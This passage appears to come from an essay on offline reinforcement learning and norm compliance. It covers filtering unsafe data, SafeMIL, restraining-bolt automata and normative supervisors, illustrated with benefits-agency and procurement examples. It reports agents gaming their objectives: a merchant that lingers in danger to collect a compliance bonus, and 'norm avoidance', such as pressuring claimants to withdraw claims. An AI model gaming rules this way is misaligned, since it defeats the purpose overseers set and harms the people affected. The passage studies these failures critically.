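Li and colleagues conclude that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a pessimistic program will rarely leave the safe states, whatever its reward. To test this, they deleted every step that incurred a cost from a safety benchmark's data and trained two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task, which had used all the data and knew the cost limit. Costs were generally low except in tasks where the robot had to move in circles. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

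If somebody deleted the benefits agency's 20 unlawful files, a sufficiently pessimistic program would wait the four weeks even though refusing at once earns more. The main danger in Lim and colleagues' approach is that the model may leave some probability on the deleted action. This would matter less with a pessimistic program, because it would also assign that action a low value.

But the good behaviour depended on somebody having selected the data by a standard of good conduct before training began. In the hopping task, the simulator's designers had decided which positions should end a run. In the safety test, the cost labels determined which steps to delete. In a task with a simulated running robot, by contrast, every recorded run lasted 1,000 steps however well or badly the robot moved, and programs with false rewards mostly did no better than plain imitation. They also generally did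 worse than programs with the true reward on data from a varied mix of policies, which offered many ways to stay within the records.

Selection can just as easily favour violations. Suppose the agency archives only files that it closed within three weeks. The 980 lawful files all took at least four weeks, so only the 20 unlawful refusals remain. A pessimistic program would then refuse every such claim on the first day, even if the reward included a heavy fine for doing so. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward will not lead to the right behaviour.

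Nor does a clean record prevent new combinations. In the procurement example, the unlawful career never leaves the states that law-abiding officials reached.

### A few examples of bad conduct

Labelling every step takes a lot of work, and people often find it easier to label a whole trajectory as bad. Organisations already collect examples, such as vehicle accidents and toxic replies reported by chatbot users. *SafeMIL* learns from 50 trajectories labelled as bad and 200 unlabelled ones.

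During training, the program repeatedly draws one group of K bad trajectories and another of K unlabelled ones. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is good, the chance that the second group contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − α)^K.

With α = 0.1, this is 10 per cent for K = 1 but 99.9 per cent for K = 64. The program learns a cost for each state and action so that the bad group has the higher average cost. It then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

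Across six simulated tasks, the method's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competitor's. It beat all the others in the three tasks with a speed limit. Results were mixed in the three navigation tasks, and in one of them a competing method kept to the constraint better. The supporting theory assumes the bad trajectories have similar costs.

*SafeMIL* therefore helps with recorded violations that resemble the examples. If all 50 examples show officers refusing claims on the first day, the program may still imitate officers who refused without inviting the claimant to reply.

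A method that also learns from bad examples offers little protection against new combinations, because it still copies recorded steps one at a time. Suppose prosecutors supplied 50 unlawful careers from another agency as bad examples, alongside the 200 lawful ones. If the program weighted the lawful careers equally, it would still combine their steps into an unlawful career 25 per cent of the time, as plain imitation did.

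### Explicit rules about sequences

A written rule can identify a violation that nobody has committed. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) use a formal logic of time to describe each way of breaking a norm, and attach a penalty to each. They turn each description into an *automaton*, a simple mechanism that moves between a few states as events occur.

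For the procurement officials, the automaton could have two ordinary states. It starts in "free", moves to "barred" when the official awards the firm a contract, and returns to "free" after two years. If the official joins the firm while the automaton is in "barred", the program receives the penalty. Adding the automaton's state to the program's state supplies the yes-or-no field that was missing from the records. The unlawful career earned 10 points and the best lawful one 9, so any penalty above 1 point makes the lawful career score higher.

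Neufeld and colleagues show that simply rewarding compliance can backfire. In their simulation, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, and a norm forbids cutting trees. Suppose the merchant earns a bonus r for every step without a violation. In a small version with a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant does better by obeying the norm than by cutting wood only if r is above about 103. But once r is above about 60, it does better by lingering in a dangerous area and collecting the bonus than by finishing its journey, so no value of r leads it to both obey the norm and finish. In a benefits office, a bonus for every week without a breach could similarly reward staff for leaving files open.

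Penalties also allow for duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty. In one test, the merchant had to avoid areas with bandits. If it entered one anyway and the bandits attacked, it had to hand over its goods instead of fighting.

| The merchant's conduct | Penalty for entering | Penalty for not handing over goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the area | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and hands over its goods when attacked | −5 | 0 | −5 |
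| Enters and fights when attacked | −5 | −120 | −125 |

If a single formula required the merchant both to avoid dangerous areas and to hand over its goods if it entered one, entering would already make the formula false, and the merchant would have no further reason to hand over its goods. Separate penalties for the two norms preserve that reason. In the test, the only route led through one dangerous area, where the merchant gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although crossing it would have brought in more resources. It did so because the researchers reset the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid another violation after the first.

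Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, applied the technique to the arcade game Pac-Man, using neural networks. Eating ghosts earns points, and programs without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a penalty for eating them, the average fell below 0.01, while one algorithm's score fell from about 1,490 to 870. With an added duty to give up a turn after eating a ghost, that algorithm averaged 0.0 breaches per game.

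Norms were harder to follow when they conflicted. One norm forbade eating ghosts, but a higher-priority norm required the program to eat one before its score reached 100. One algorithm broke the higher-priority norm in 41 per cent of games and won 18 per cent, while another broke it in 4 per cent and won 82 per cent.

The researchers also had to choose the size of each penalty. They argue against always putting the most important norm first, because a self-driving car that must above all avoid collisions would never leave the garage. They ran 100 trials for each set of norms to find suitable penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* presents a method that calculates the penalties and allows norms to change without retraining, which the original technique requires after each change.

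A component outside the policy can also enforce norms. The *normative supervisor* in Neufeld's (2023) *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks the available actions in each state and removes those that break a norm. If every action breaks one, it offers a "lesser evil". Neufeld found that the supervisor and penalties during training were each effective but flawed, and that they worked best together.

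All these programs learned by trial and error in simple games. With fixed records, an engineer could run each old file through the automata, add the automata's states to it and calculate the penalties. This should work for the procurement officials, because the rule determines the penalty even for a career nobody has had. It could also help when the law changes. A business newly required to report cash transactions of $1,000 could put the new threshold into its supervisor on the day the order takes effect.

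A rule is less useful when circumstances change but the law does not. The rule that destitute claimants must have money within ten days defines a breach, but it contains no information about the registry becoming slower. If the program still predicts that certificates will arrive within a week, it will keep requesting them, and checking the rule will reveal the breach only when the payment is late.

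### Rules that a program can avoid

An automaton can detect a violation only if its input includes the relevant events. The Pac-Man study assumes that every state is labelled with the relevant facts, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption for many real problems. If the office never records whether a claimant received an invitation to reply, no automaton can check for one. Structuring is even harder to detect, because the violation depends on the purpose of the deposits.

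Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a further problem called *norm avoidance*, in which a program learns to game the norms, for example by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Structuring is a human example. If the four-week wait applies only to open claims, a benefits program might learn to press claimants to withdraw theirs.

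Alcaraz also notes that people often have to write the norms by hand, and that exceptions can be harder to specify than the norms. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons for exceptions from data, which could reduce this work.

### Violations that nobody labelled

Each of these remedies requires somebody to recognise bad conduct or state the norm. Byrd's spoofing detector did too, since it learned from a spoofing program he had written. But the remedies differ in how much less effective they become when people miss some violations.

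Suppose auditors find only 12 of the agency's 20 unlawful refusals. With cost labels, the average recorded cost of a first-day refusal falls from 1 to 0.6. A limit of zero would still rule out such refusals if the program estimated this average correctly, but a limit of 10 in 1,000 files would now allow nearly 17 of them.

Filtering is much more fragile. If the agency deletes the 12 files and misses 8, first-day refusals are still within the support, and a support-constrained policy will refuse every such claim, as before. A single missed file would have the same effect if the constraint had no threshold. *SafeMIL* should work better, because the 8 unlabelled refusals closely resemble the 12 bad examples and would probably receive little weight. If the files contain the dates, a written rule requires no auditors, because the agency can use it to find every refusal made less than four weeks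 after the claim.

Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones. Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and raised their recorded rewards. Several methods performed much worse as the share of relabelled runs grew. In one simulator, CPQ's reward fell substantially while its cost rose.

If nobody at the agency realises that first-day refusals are unlawful, nobody will label costs, delete files, supply bad examples or write a rule, and a support-constrained policy will refuse all 1,000 claims. The cautious imitator that asks a human for help would probably not ask here either, because models trained on 1,000 files would give similar estimates of how often officials refuse these claims on the first day, about 2 per cent.
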